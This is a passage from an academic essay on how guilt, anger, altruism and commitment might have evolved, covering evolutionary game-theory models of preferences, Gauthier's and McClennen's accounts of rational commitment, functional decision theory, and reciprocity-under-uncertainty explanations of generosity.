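Whether altruism or spite is the beneficial distortion depends on the game. For games with a single equilibrium, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2005), in *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences*, derive a rule based on whether the other player's effort helps or harms, whether one player's effort encourages or discourages the other's, and whether the distortion makes a player try harder. Under further conditions, they also show that the population converges to one particular degree of distortion from any starting mix that includes all types.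 A stability test would show only that a type lasts once it is common.

The same mathematics applies to mistaken beliefs. In one of their examples, players misjudge the return on their own effort, and overconfidence is stable whether the players are teammates or rivals. With *m* at 1 and *k* at 0.5, their formula gives a population that believes *m* is about 1.09. These people work harder than selfish players with accurate beliefs and earn 0.463 each. So even when selection can work only through visible distortions, it can act on people's beliefs instead of what they want, and overconfidence can secure some of the same advantage as altruism.

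The theorem is also limited to games in which players can adjust their actions by small amounts, which matters for promises and threats. The trustee in the trust game cannot do this. Guilt too weak to make him honour the trust has no effect on anyone's behaviour, so selection would not favour the first small steps towards a useful conscience.

### The secret handshake

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied randomly matched people playing games with a fixed list of actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and allowed them any preferences over the outcomes. They found that when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning here that no other strategy would give both players more if both used it.

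The argument for this result is called the secret handshake. Imagine a population of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma above, where everyone earns 2. A few mutants appear who feel so guilty about cheating a cooperator that they would rather cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. They defect against the resident defectors and earn 2, the same as residents earn. When two mutants meet, they recognise each other, cooperate and earn 4. Their average is therefore higher than the residents', and they spread. Such mutants can undermine any inefficient outcome, because they can copy the residents' behaviour with residents and do something better among themselves.

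In the game of joint effort, though, altruists with an *α* of 1/3 were stable at a payoff of 0.469, although 0.5 was possible. They were stable only because all the mutants had preferences of the same simple form. A mutant who is equally willing to make any effort can match the residents' effort of 0.75 when paired with them and make an effort of 1 with its own kind, so the altruists are not stable against it. The predicted outcome depends on which preferences the modeller includes, and nobody knows which ones mutation could have supplied.

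Herold and Kuzmics extended this by allowing preferences that depend on the partner's preferences, as when someone likes kind people and hates cruel ones. Almost any outcome can then be stable, as long as it gives players more than the lowest payoff a hostile partner could force on them. Residents can punish newcomers just for their type, even newcomers who would have improved the outcome. So it is hard to predict from observability alone that selection will favour guilt, anger or any other particular trait.

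### Hidden and half-hidden preferences

Altered preferences lose their advantage when nobody can see them. Two papers from 2001, one by Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya and the other by Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, showed this for large populations in which people meet at random. Dekel and colleagues confirmed it for their own games. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material payoffs, so people behave as selfish players could have behaved. In the game of joint effort, an altruist with an *α* of 1/3 whom selfish players cannot recognise earns 0.441 while they earn 0.444, because he works harder than is good for him and his partners don't adjust their effort in response.

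A hidden conscience can still survive if it never affects behaviour, for example when no truster hands over her money. The result also requires a large population. Alger notes that in small populations, selfish residents may change their behaviour when a mutant arrives, and in many games they then no longer resist invasion by the mutant.

Dekel and colleagues also examined partly visible preferences. They found that efficient play remains necessary when preferences are almost perfectly visible, and that selfish play remains necessary when they are almost invisible. But even a small chance of recognising others' preferences can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium that would be stable if nobody could recognise them.

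The prisoner's dilemma shows how. Let each mutant recognise another with probability *p*, and cooperate only then. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 4. When two mutants meet, each therefore loses 2*p* on average by cooperating and gains 4*p* from the other's cooperation, which brings their average to 2 + 2*p*. That is more than the residents' 2 however small *p* is. (The mutants' guilt has to be very strong, since they will often cooperate with someone who fails to recognise them.)

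Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on the kind of evidence people get. Dekel and colleagues assumed that a player usually learns nothing about his partner's preferences but occasionally learns them exactly. If he instead always gets a hint that reveals very little, the selfish equilibrium is stable again, provided each player would strictly lose by departing from it. When mutants are rare, most people who show a faint sign of being one are residents, so players do better to ignore the sign. An occasional unmistakable blush could therefore help honesty spread more than a face that always looks slightly trustworthy.

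Partial visibility can also produce weaker feelings. Suppose that players in the game of joint effort recognise a partner's type only half the time, and that the partner knows when they do. By the same reasoning as before, the stable *α* is about 0.15 instead of 1/3. Altruism wastes effort when the partner doesn't see it, so selection favours less of it.

Heifetz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for overconfidence. In their example, players observe each other's confidence with random error, and the population still does not become unbiased. They report related results for players who cannot see each other's types in some encounters, or who send signals that lower their payoff more the further the signals depart from the truth. All of these results come from a particular game. Heifetz and colleagues could not extend their theorem to imperfect observation in general, because games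 with hidden information usually have many equilibria and a distortion may have a different effect in each.

### When like meets like

Unselfish preferences can survive even when others can't observe them, if people tend to meet others of their own type. Relatives inherit preferences from the same ancestors, and people also mix with neighbours and those who share their religion. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency by the probability *r* that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. If meetings are random, *r* is zero.

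They found that selection then favours a type that they call *homo moralis*. Such a person cares partly about his own payoff and partly about what he would earn if his partner did the same as he does. If *κ* (kappa) is the weight on the second concern, he maximises

(1 − *κ*) × own payoff + *κ* × own payoff if both acted as he does.

Alger and Weibull compare the second concern to Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The stable degree of morality is *κ* = *r*.

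The prisoner's dilemma shows why *κ* matches *r*. When *homo moralis* faces a cooperator, he values cooperating at 4 and defecting at 6(1 − *κ*) + 2*κ*, or 6 − 4*κ*, so he cooperates if *κ* is more than one half. If a few defectors appear in a population of cooperators, each meets another defector with probability *r* and a cooperator otherwise, and earns 6 − 4*r* on average. The defectors fail if *r* is more than one half. When *κ* equals *r*, *homo moralis* values each act at exactly what a rare mutant would earn by it. Since he picks the act with the highest value, no mutant can do better.

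The theorem requires technical conditions, including continuous payoffs and a single best reply for moral players at equilibrium, and it does not rule out mutants who behave just as the residents do. More important for commitment, the moral type does well because its good behaviour benefits others of the same type, and a moral person gains nothing by influencing what others expect of him. Between strangers who meet at random, *r* is zero, so the theorem predicts selfishness. It can explain decency among kin and neighbours, but not why someone would return a lost envelope to a stranger.

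Morality of this kind is also hard to classify as either a change in preferences or a change in reasoning, the two remedies for the commitment problem. In the model, only the preferences of *Homo moralis* have changed, since he still picks the best act at each moment according to a fixed utility function. But he asks what would happen if everyone acted as he does, which sounds like a different way of reasoning.

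Alger and Weibull argue that morality can differ sharply from altruism. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts a hare gets 1. Suppose everyone hunts hares. An altruist has no reason to switch, because if he went after the stag alone, he would lose his hare and his partner would gain nothing. A moral person with a *κ* of 0.6 values the stag at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and goes after it. If *r* is also 0.6, a few mutants who always hunt stags would earn the same 1.2 on average and could invade the altruists.

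Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute that moral preferences generally beat altruistic ones. They found a game in which moral players have no equilibrium of the kind the theorem considers. These players' payoffs therefore can't be computed, and they count as stable because there are no payoffs to test against the definition. Letting players randomise fixes this, and it can be done in two ways. Under one, moral players and altruists behave differently, and altruists win. Under the other, moral players can resist invasion, but altruists could also do everything that moral players do in equilibrium. The stag hunt fits this second pattern, since altruists can hunt stags too, but they can also get stuck hunting hares. Either way, preferences that include some regard for others survive even when other players can't observe them.

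Relatives often know each other's characters well, and then both mechanisms operate at once. Alger reports that the stable level of altruism between such relatives is greater than *r* when one person's effort encourages the other's effort, and smaller than *r* when it discourages the other's effort. She suggests that generosity within families may vary around the world for this reason. Whale hunters in the Arctic depended on teamwork, whereas on a farm one relative's work may have made another's less necessary.

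### Choosing partners

In most of these models people are matched at random, but Frank's cooperators chose each other. Wang and Wu add this choice to the indirect approach in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023, revised August 2026). They look for stable matches, in which no two people would both prefer each other to their current partners.

When everyone can see everyone's preferences, neither selfishness nor concern for the common good is sure to survive selection. Selfish pairs may get stuck in a poor equilibrium, such as mutual defection. People who care only about the total payoff avoid this but accept bad terms. Suppose a job needs a leader, who earns 4, and an assistant, who earns 2, and no other arrangement produces as much. Someone who cares only about the total will willingly assist every time, while a partner who insists on leading earns twice as much.

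One type that avoids both problems puts efficiency first and, among efficient outcomes, wants the most for itself. An assistant of this type who always earned 2 would find another in the same position, and the two would take turns leading and earn 3 each. No pair can produce more than 6, so when this type earns at least 3, no other type can average more than 3. The other successful type is parochial. It values only partnerships with its own kind and wants the largest total within them. Its members may share unequally, but whatever one loses, another gains.

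The parochial type still succeeds when preferences are hidden, but the first type can fail. Suppose people see only labels and have correct beliefs about which types carry which label. A dissatisfied assistant of the first type may prefer to stay where he is, because proposing to take turns might attract a stranger of another type who takes advantage of him. A parochial person doesn't face this risk, since he gets no satisfaction from dealing with other types and so loses nothing if the newcomer is of another type. Parochial people keep leaving until they have found each other, and in any stable outcome people are sorted by label.

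Wang and Wu thus use people's choices to derive the sorting that Alger and Weibull assumed. However, they describe only the final sorting, not how people reach it. They suggest informally that people might learn about each other by watching who leaves whom and what happens next, which would require those events to be public. The parochial people in their model must also care about a partner's inner type even when they cannot see it. The result fits loyalty to a group better than guilt towards a stranger.

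### Samuelson's complaint

The economist Larry Samuelson raised two objections to this literature, which Heifetz and colleagues restate. The first is that modellers tailor the preferences they study to the game at hand. The theorem largely answers this objection, because it covers almost every game and almost every distortion. The second is that most of the results assume that people can see each other's preferences, which nobody has shown to be a reasonable assumption. Samuelson argued in 2001 that the approach could meet this objection only if the models explained observability rather than assuming it.

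The game of joint effort shows why he was right. An altruist among selfish players benefits if others can recognise his preferences, but a selfish player among altruists benefits from concealing his. Once recognisable altruists are common, selection therefore favours selfish players who imitate them. Economists have since built models in which the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences.

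## The case that reasoning alone could secure commitment

In models of the indirect evolutionary approach, selection can change what people want but not how they choose. Some philosophers and decision theorists think a change in how people choose would be enough to secure commitment. On their view, an agent who cares only about his own payoff can keep costly promises, and perhaps carry out costly threats, because he understands that he does better by being the sort of agent who does so.

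### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier made the best-known version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared two self-interested types. A straightforward maximiser always picks the act with the highest payoff to himself. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people he expects to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. Both might play tit for tat in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas, but Edward McClennen (1988) notes in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that only the constrained maximiser still cooperates in the last round, and only if he thinks the other player is one too. McClennen adds that this disposition gives the agent better opportunities rather than leading to better choices, because others let him into arrangements from which they exclude a straightforward maximiser.

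Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Let *p* be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for a cooperator, and so cooperates while the other defects. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

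In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, two players who both defect get 2 each. A constrained maximiser gets 2 more than this when he and another recognise each other, and 2 less when someone exploits him. A straightforward maximiser gets 4 more when he exploits someone. On average they earn:

constrained: 2 + 2*rp* − 2(1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 2 + 4*rq*

The constrained maximiser therefore does better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. Recognition has to be just over twice as likely as exploitation when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, and more than eleven times as likely when only a tenth of people are. The following table uses *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2.

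| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser earns | Straightforward maximiser earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 3.40 | 2.72 |

With these chances, constrained maximisers come out ahead only if they make up more than a third of the population, so this way of reasoning is as hard to get started as honesty is in Frank's model. But if nobody can fool them (*q* is zero), any chance of recognising one another is enough, as it was for the mutants with the secret handshake.

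### Judging the plan instead of the act

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives a fuller account of how such a person would reason. He retells Hume's harvest story with a farmer who will sell his farm and retire to Florida once his crops are in, so his reputation will no longer matter to him. The farmer is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will get him help. But he can't sincerely promise to do something if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to. If acting rationally always means doing what is best from then on, a rational farmer who knows he is rational cannot give the assurance, and he harvests alone.

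Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about what he has reason to do. For him, a good way of deliberating makes the agent's life go well, and it can do this through the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. An agent deciding whether to keep a promise should therefore ask whether he will do better by keeping it than he would have done if he had never committed himself. In the trust game, the trustee gets 2 if he honours the trust and would have got 1 if he had given no assurance, so he honours it. The 3 he could get by cheating does not count, because he could not have given a sincere assurance while planning to cheat.

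Under this test, people may break foolish promises. Someone who promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he has to prepare for an important interview, may stay home, since he would have been better off making no promise. But someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 must still pay the full $100, provided the object is worth that much to the buyer.

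Gauthier also applies his view to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking would only make you ill. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, but Gauthier thinks you should drink. He points out that if it were the only way to convince the scholar, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin at eight. Making up your mind to drink brings the same million without the night on the couch.

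Threats are harder to justify in this way, because an agent has to carry out a threat only after it has failed, whereas he has to keep a promise only after it has worked. Suppose Frank's Jones threatens to prosecute, and Smith steals the briefcase anyway. Going to court will cost Jones $300, while dropping the matter leaves him $200 down, the same as if he had made no threat. By Gauthier's test he should drop it. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had earlier defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence, but he withdraws that defence in this paper.

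Gauthier does allow threats that are part of a beneficial policy. For example, a responder in the 4-euro ultimatum game might adopt a policy of refusing any offer below 2 euros. If eight proposers out of ten believe her and offer 2, while the other two offer 1 and are refused, she earns 16 euros. Without the policy she would have earned 10, so she can rationally refuse even the offers that show her threat has failed. No policy can justify what he calls an apocalyptic threat, because carrying it out would wipe out everything the policy had gained. The builders of the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* could not have replaced it with Gauthier's reasoning.

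### Resolute choice

McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), starts from the problem that a person's later self may not do what the earlier self planned. He distinguishes three kinds of chooser. A myopic trustee plans to honour the trust, then cheats once he has the money. A sophisticated trustee foresees this and considers only plans he would carry out. He might pay a guarantor 0.5 to make cheating unprofitable, leaving him with 1.5. A resolute trustee adopts the plan to honour the trust, carries it out because it was the best plan, and gets 2 without a guarantor. McClennen's *Rethinking rational cooperation* describes this capacity as coordination with one's own future selves and extends it to cooperation between people.

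According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when he makes it and when he carries it out, and he can because planning saves resources that he values at both times. In the example, he saves the guarantor's fee. The defence is more convincing beforehand than afterwards, since a trustee who already has the money could save the fee and still cheat. McClennen can answer that such a trustee was never resolute, and that a truster who could tell would not have trusted him. Like Gauthier's answer, this depends on whether the truster can tell.

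McClennen denies that a resolute agent ever acts against his preferences among the acts open to him at the time, although resolute choice is usually understood to leave preferences alone. The trustee prefers 3 to 2 when he looks at the outcomes separately, but given his plan, he prefers to honour it. McClennen suggests that preferences which vary with context in this way can be useful and therefore rational. This makes resolute choice more like guilt than it first appears, but the resolute trustee wants to honour the trust only because he has worked out that this was the best plan, whereas a guilty trustee doesn't have to work anything out.

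### Functional and updateless decision theory

In causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories, an agent asks which of his acts would cause the best outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that he ask which output of his decision procedure would do so. They compare an agent and someone who predicts him accurately to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which will both show 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048 although neither affects the other. In one example, two people who reason identically play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Causal reasoners defect, because neither can influence the other, and get $1,000 each. Functional reasoners each know that the other will reach the same conclusion, so they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

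In the trust game, a functional trustee compares the two conclusions his reasoning could reach. If the truster models that reasoning correctly, he gets 1 if he concludes that he should cheat and 2 if he concludes that he should honour the trust. If her forecast is right only with probability *a*, concluding that he should honour the trust brings him 1 + *a* on average, and concluding that he should cheat brings him 3 − 2*a*. Honouring is therefore better when she is right more than two thirds of the time. He doesn't need a guarantor or any other binding arrangement.

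Once he is holding the money, though, he knows that she has trusted him, and he could simply take the 3. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, he would not, because an updateless trustee acts on the policy that looked best before he knew what she would do. Yudkowsky and Soares report that a functional reasoner also does well in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In this version of the trust game, a driver will save a traveller from dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach the city.

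An updateless agent can also make the one-off threats that Gauthier's agent cannot. Suppose Smith would certainly steal from Jones if Jones never prosecuted, but a known policy of prosecuting would deter him nine times out of ten. Jones would lose an average of $30 with the policy and $200 without it. An updateless Jones therefore goes to court even after the threat has failed. Gauthier once defended this kind of reasoning, but he gave it up because a person who carries out a failed threat is acting on an expectation he now knows was mistaken.

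Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish forecasts that depend on an agent's decision, because they are based on a model of her reasoning, from merely statistical links. They imagine a world in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A functional reasoner smokes in that world, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on her decision. For the same reason, a functional trustee would cheat a truster who chose him only for his honest-looking face. His decision had no influence on her trust, so he gains nothing by honouring it.

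### Emotion as a substitute for reasoning

If these theories are right, a good enough reasoner could be trustworthy without feeling guilt and, on the updateless view, could deter thieves without feeling anger. The emotions would then be substitutes for reasoning that our ancestors could not do. A trustee who honours a trust by reasoning has to compare whole plans, allow for how the truster will predict him, and stick to his conclusion once he has the money, whereas a trustee who is prone to guilt only has to dread feeling it. The guilt-prone trustee may also keep foolish promises that Gauthier's test would let him break, as we would expect if guilt is a rough substitute for reasoning.

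Uzan-Milofsky (2009), in *Shall We Be Resolute?*, asks whether people can change their way of deliberating as Gauthier and McClennen propose. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that it is not easy to adopt a belief just because having it would be profitable. Someone who thinks retaliation pointless can't easily persuade himself that it is rational. But evolution would not have required anyone to be persuaded. If some of our ancestors happened to think retaliation rational and had more children as a result, this way of reasoning could have spread whether or not they could justify it.

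### Rational to acquire, irrational to act on

Gauthier's argument has two steps, as MacIntosh outlines it in *Two Gauthiers?*. First, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because it brings the highest payoff one can get in practice. Second, once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit accepts that the first step may be correct but rejects the second.

In one of Parfit's examples, two people who can read each other live on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless the victim gives him a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse, but later said that a person need not stick to a disposition once he learns that acquiring it made his life worse.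 Parfit then changes the example so that the disposition once saved the victim's life and rescuers have just landed on the beach. Since acquiring the disposition did not make the victim's life worse, the revised view still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut and die, which Parfit finds absurd.

If Gauthier instead required a disposition to be beneficial at the moment of acting, he would lose his case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps the trustee while the truster is deciding whether to hand over the money. Once he has it, he would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to cheat.

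Parfit uses the term "rational irrationality" for cases in which a person has good reason to make himself act irrationally. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational, but Parfit denies that this makes it rational for the man to burn his manuscripts while under its influence.

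The objection is strong against the claim that a useful disposition makes every act it leads to rational. It doesn't show that agents with such dispositions would do badly, nor does Parfit suggest this. He says the ordinary theory of self-interest also implies that people should acquire these dispositions if they can. It differs from Gauthier's theory only on whether the resulting acts are rational. Selection depends on payoffs, so this disagreement doesn't affect which dispositions would have spread.

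### Circular rules and hidden reasoning

Another objection that would matter for selection is that constrained maximisation is circular. If two people each cooperate on condition that the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules, and nothing determines which will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one player's rule is to copy the other, and the other's rule is to do the opposite of the first, no pair of acts fits both rules. Ross and Dumouchel agree with the economist Ken Binmore that games which allow constrained maximisation make no consistent mathematical sense.

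This objection applies mainly to games in which both players move at once. In the trust game, only the truster has to forecast what the other player will do, because the trustee moves second. Even for simultaneous moves, the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote computer programs that approximate Gauthier's rule and cooperate with copies of themselves. Danielson's preferred rule, reciprocal cooperation, cooperates only with players who would otherwise defect. It does as well as Gauthier's rule against its own kind, and it gets 6 instead of 4 from anyone who cooperates unconditionally. A purely self-interested reasoner would therefore exploit unconditional cooperators, whereas a person with a conscience would feel guilty about doing so.

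The other objection is that people can't reliably signal how they are disposed to act. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls the assumption that they can the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and accuses both Frank and Gauthier of it. He argues that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. That alone doesn't refute Gauthier, whose argument allows for some exploitation. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than the other half as long as *p* is more than three times *q*, and newspaper stories don't show whether it is. Still, Binmore is right that the argument needs dispositions to be partly visible. Parfit says that Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other, and Parfit thinks the argument fails without it.

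A decision rule may be harder to see than a feeling, since guilt may show in a blush but a resolution to stick to a plan has no obvious outward sign. Better reasoning by the trustee therefore does nothing to keep out mimics, who would pass as resolute while deciding afresh at each step.

### Does Frank need Gauthier?

Ross and Dumouchel think that Frank's theory depends on constrained maximisation and fails with it, but that Frank discovered something real and described it wrongly. He treats emotions as inner states, whereas they regard them as public signals whose meaning comes from conventions that evolved culturally. People use these signals to settle which game they are playing. For example, two neighbours could treat a favour as a one-off exchange or as the beginning of a friendship, and a show of warmth can settle which it is. *Emotions, Signalling and Strategic Coordination* develops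 a related view, in which emotional displays show others how strongly someone wants something in a bargain.

Frank's theory doesn't need Gauthier's rule, however. A trustee prone to guilt chooses the act he most prefers at each moment, and ordinary game theory handles him without circularity. Güth, Yaari and their successors built their models on agents like him. The charge of inconsistency therefore doesn't apply to this version of the theory, though the objection about visibility does. In his 2004 reply to Ross and Dumouchel, Frank defended the idea that people can detect sincerity. In their rejoinder, *Sincerity is Just Consistency* (2004), Ross and Dumouchel kept to a view that leaves no hidden inner state to detect. But consistent behaviour is little help to a truster meeting a stranger, because she hasn't seen any of it yet.

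### Different acts or different names

The two camps expect the same behaviour when a truster can read the trustee, and disagree only about what to call it, but in other situations they expect different behaviour. The table assumes that the emotions are strong enough to affect what people do, that nobody is watching the finder of the envelope or has tried to predict what he will do, and that the threat was worth making.

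| Situation | Guilt or anger | Gauthier's test of 1994 | Updateless policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A truster who can read the trustee hands over the money | honours the trust | honours the trust | honours the trust |
| A truster who cannot read him hands over the money | honours the trust | cheats | cheats |
| Someone finds a stranger's lost envelope | returns it | keeps it | keeps it |
| A thief ignores a single threat | goes to court | drops the matter | goes to court |

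The reasoners cheat a truster who cannot tell whether they are sincere, because an insincere promise persuades her just as well as a sincere one. They keep the envelope because its owner was not relying on them when it was dropped.

The experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues is a partial test. In one version, players could not send messages and kept changing partners, so second players had no threat to live up to and no way to show what kind of person they were. Either sort of reasoner would have accepted the dollar left after a grab, but most second players gave it up to punish the first player, which looks like anger. Binmore instead attributes such results to social norms that people bring into the laboratory from everyday life, where they deal with the same people repeatedly. He thinks that in most games people drop these norms once they have had enough practice. In experiments where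 players can contribute to a common fund, he reports, about 90 percent end up contributing nothing.

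## The case that these emotions did not evolve for commitment

If people bring habits from repeated dealings into one-off games, as Binmore suggests, guilt and anger may have evolved for reasons unrelated to making promises and threats believable. They could still lead people to return a stranger's money or take revenge even when it leaves them worse off. Some of these rival explanations have an advantage over Frank's because they don't require people to be able to tell what others are feeling.

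### Generosity as a cheap mistake

People rarely know for certain that they will never meet someone again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that selection for ordinary reciprocity would therefore make people generous even in encounters that look like one-offs. Someone who cheats a stranger who turns out to be a new neighbour may lose years of mutual help, a much greater loss than one unreturned favour.

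Suppose a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, so two people who help each other gain 2 each per round. Cheating a partner who plays tit for tat brings 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating with him brings 2 if they never meet again, and 2*n* if the relationship lasts *n* rounds. If *p* is the probability that it lasts, cooperating is better when

2*p*(*n* − 1) > 1.

When lasting relationships average ten rounds, a 6 percent chance of one is enough.

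Delton and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 10,000 generations of selection. Each generation had 500 agents, who met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Their main example used the payoffs above, and half the pairs met only once. Each agent first received a cue, a number that tended to be higher in pairs that would meet again but could be misleading. The agent then either played tit for tat or defected throughout.

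In one set of simulations, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue. What evolved was how often they cooperated when they believed they would never see their partner again. The figure started near zero and rose to these levels:

| Chance that an agent who expects a one-off encounter is wrong | Average length of lasting relationships | How often such agents evolved to cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- |
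| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In another set of simulations, agents always defected if they believed an encounter was a one-off, and selection acted on how much evidence they needed before believing it. They evolved to need so much evidence that they cooperated in about 60 percent of real one-off encounters and defected in only 1 percent of lasting relationships. Selection could therefore produce generosity by changing either motives or beliefs, as it could in the models of overconfidence by Heifetz and colleagues.

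Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, apply the argument to a traveller who tips in a restaurant abroad that he will never visit again. Frank thinks the tip helps maintain the traveller's conscience. Krasnow and Delton think he tips because his mind evolved to treat almost every encounter as one that might continue. Delton and colleagues add that people also can't be sure nobody is watching, which could explain why someone returns a lost envelope. The generosity may be just as sincere as in Frank's theory, since they think selection may have made people generous even when there is no gain in sight.

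### Cheating first and making amends

The simulated agents could not defect at first and then cooperate if the relationship continued. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner pointed out in 2011 that an agent who did this would lose less by misjudging a stranger. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues agree that such agents would weaken the effect, but deny that they would reverse it.

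Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested this by rerunning the model with other strategies. When he replaced the permanent defectors with agents who defect once and then cooperate, generosity in one-off encounters became less common. He then tried defectors who make amends only to partners who do not retaliate, together with a few agents who forgive a single defection. Generosity fell in all 750 combinations of costs, benefits and uncertainty, and in most it virtually disappeared. A forgiving partner lets a defector keep the gain from cheating once and still cooperates with him afterwards, so agents have little reason to cooperate at the start.

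Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains...*, reply that their model predicts this result. In Zefferman's last population, defecting first is best even in a relationship that is certain to last, so an agent who mistakes a lasting relationship for a one-off loses nothing. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also shows that the explanation depends on which strategies our ancestors met, because uncertainty makes people generous to strangers only if cooperating from the start is the best way to begin a long relationship. Delton and colleagues also object that hesitant agents do not behave like people, who are often generous on the first move. That is true, but it doesn't explain why selection made people this way.

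*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) describes another kind of agent that could evolve, one that defects by intuition but cooperates when it thinks and sees that its choice will have later repercussions. A mind adapted to repeated dealings might therefore be selfish by default and cooperate only after reflection.

Akdeniz and van Veelen raise two further objections. The first is that people in laboratory games distinguish quite accurately between a high and a low chance of playing again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't tell one-off encounters from repeated ones. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the agents in the first set of simulations also judged the chances accurately and cooperated anyway. The second is that important favours may come up rarely, even between people who meet often.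 Two people may meet every day, but one of them may have a chance to save the other's life, or betray him, only once in decades. In the formula above, *n* should therefore count only high-stakes rounds, and if it is below 1.5, cooperating is not advantageous even when the two are certain to keep meeting.

### Anger as bargaining

The simulations of generosity do not explain why people refuse low offers or take revenge, because the agents had no way to punish anyone at a cost to themselves. The same school of psychologists explains anger separately. Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, describe an emotion as a program that coordinates attention, memory, physiology and behaviour in a situation that our ancestors faced repeatedly. The program produces the response that had the best average results for them, so a particular outburst today may not benefit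 the angry person.

With Aaron Sell, they argue that anger is a way of bargaining for other people to give your interests more weight in their decisions. Suppose a colleague can gain 10 by doing something that costs you 30. If he gives your losses a quarter of the weight he gives his own, your loss counts as 7.5 to him, which is less than his gain, so he goes ahead. If your anger makes him raise that weight to half, your loss counts as 15 and he holds back. You can get him to raise it by threatening to harm him or to stop helping him.

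Krasnow and Delton cite evidence that people punish when this kind of bargaining is likely to work. People are more aggressive if they are physically strong or have allies, and they punish more if they expect the offender to wrong them again or if it will earn them a reputation for defending their interests. They are also harder on someone they intend to cooperate with later. People also punish in anonymous one-off games, where there is nothing to bargain for, but Krasnow and Delton do not find this puzzling. Men are attracted to women who use contraception, and this does not mean that attraction did not evolve for reproduction.

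Punishing an offender also benefits everyone else he deals with, so each person might leave the punishing to others. Krasnow and Delton describe simulations, with groups of up to 25, in which a moderate willingness to punish evolved anyway. The offenders learned to cooperate, and the punishers went on living with them long enough to benefit.

Jones, in Frank's example, does not fit this pattern. He is about to move away and will have no future dealings with Smith, so his anger can help him only by deterring the theft beforehand. On the bargaining view, such anger is a by-product of anger that helps people in continuing relationships. The extra punishment of future partners supports the bargaining view, since Frank's theory gives no particular reason for it. In the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, people punished much less when punishing became more expensive, but both theories predict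 that. The two theories can also both be true, because a threat made in bargaining works only if the other side believes it.

### Kinship and competition between groups

Biologists usually use kinship to explain help that leaves the helper worse off. The geneticist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the two are related, *b* is the relative's gain, and *c* is the helper's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, *r* must be more than one half, the same threshold as in Alger and Weibull's model.

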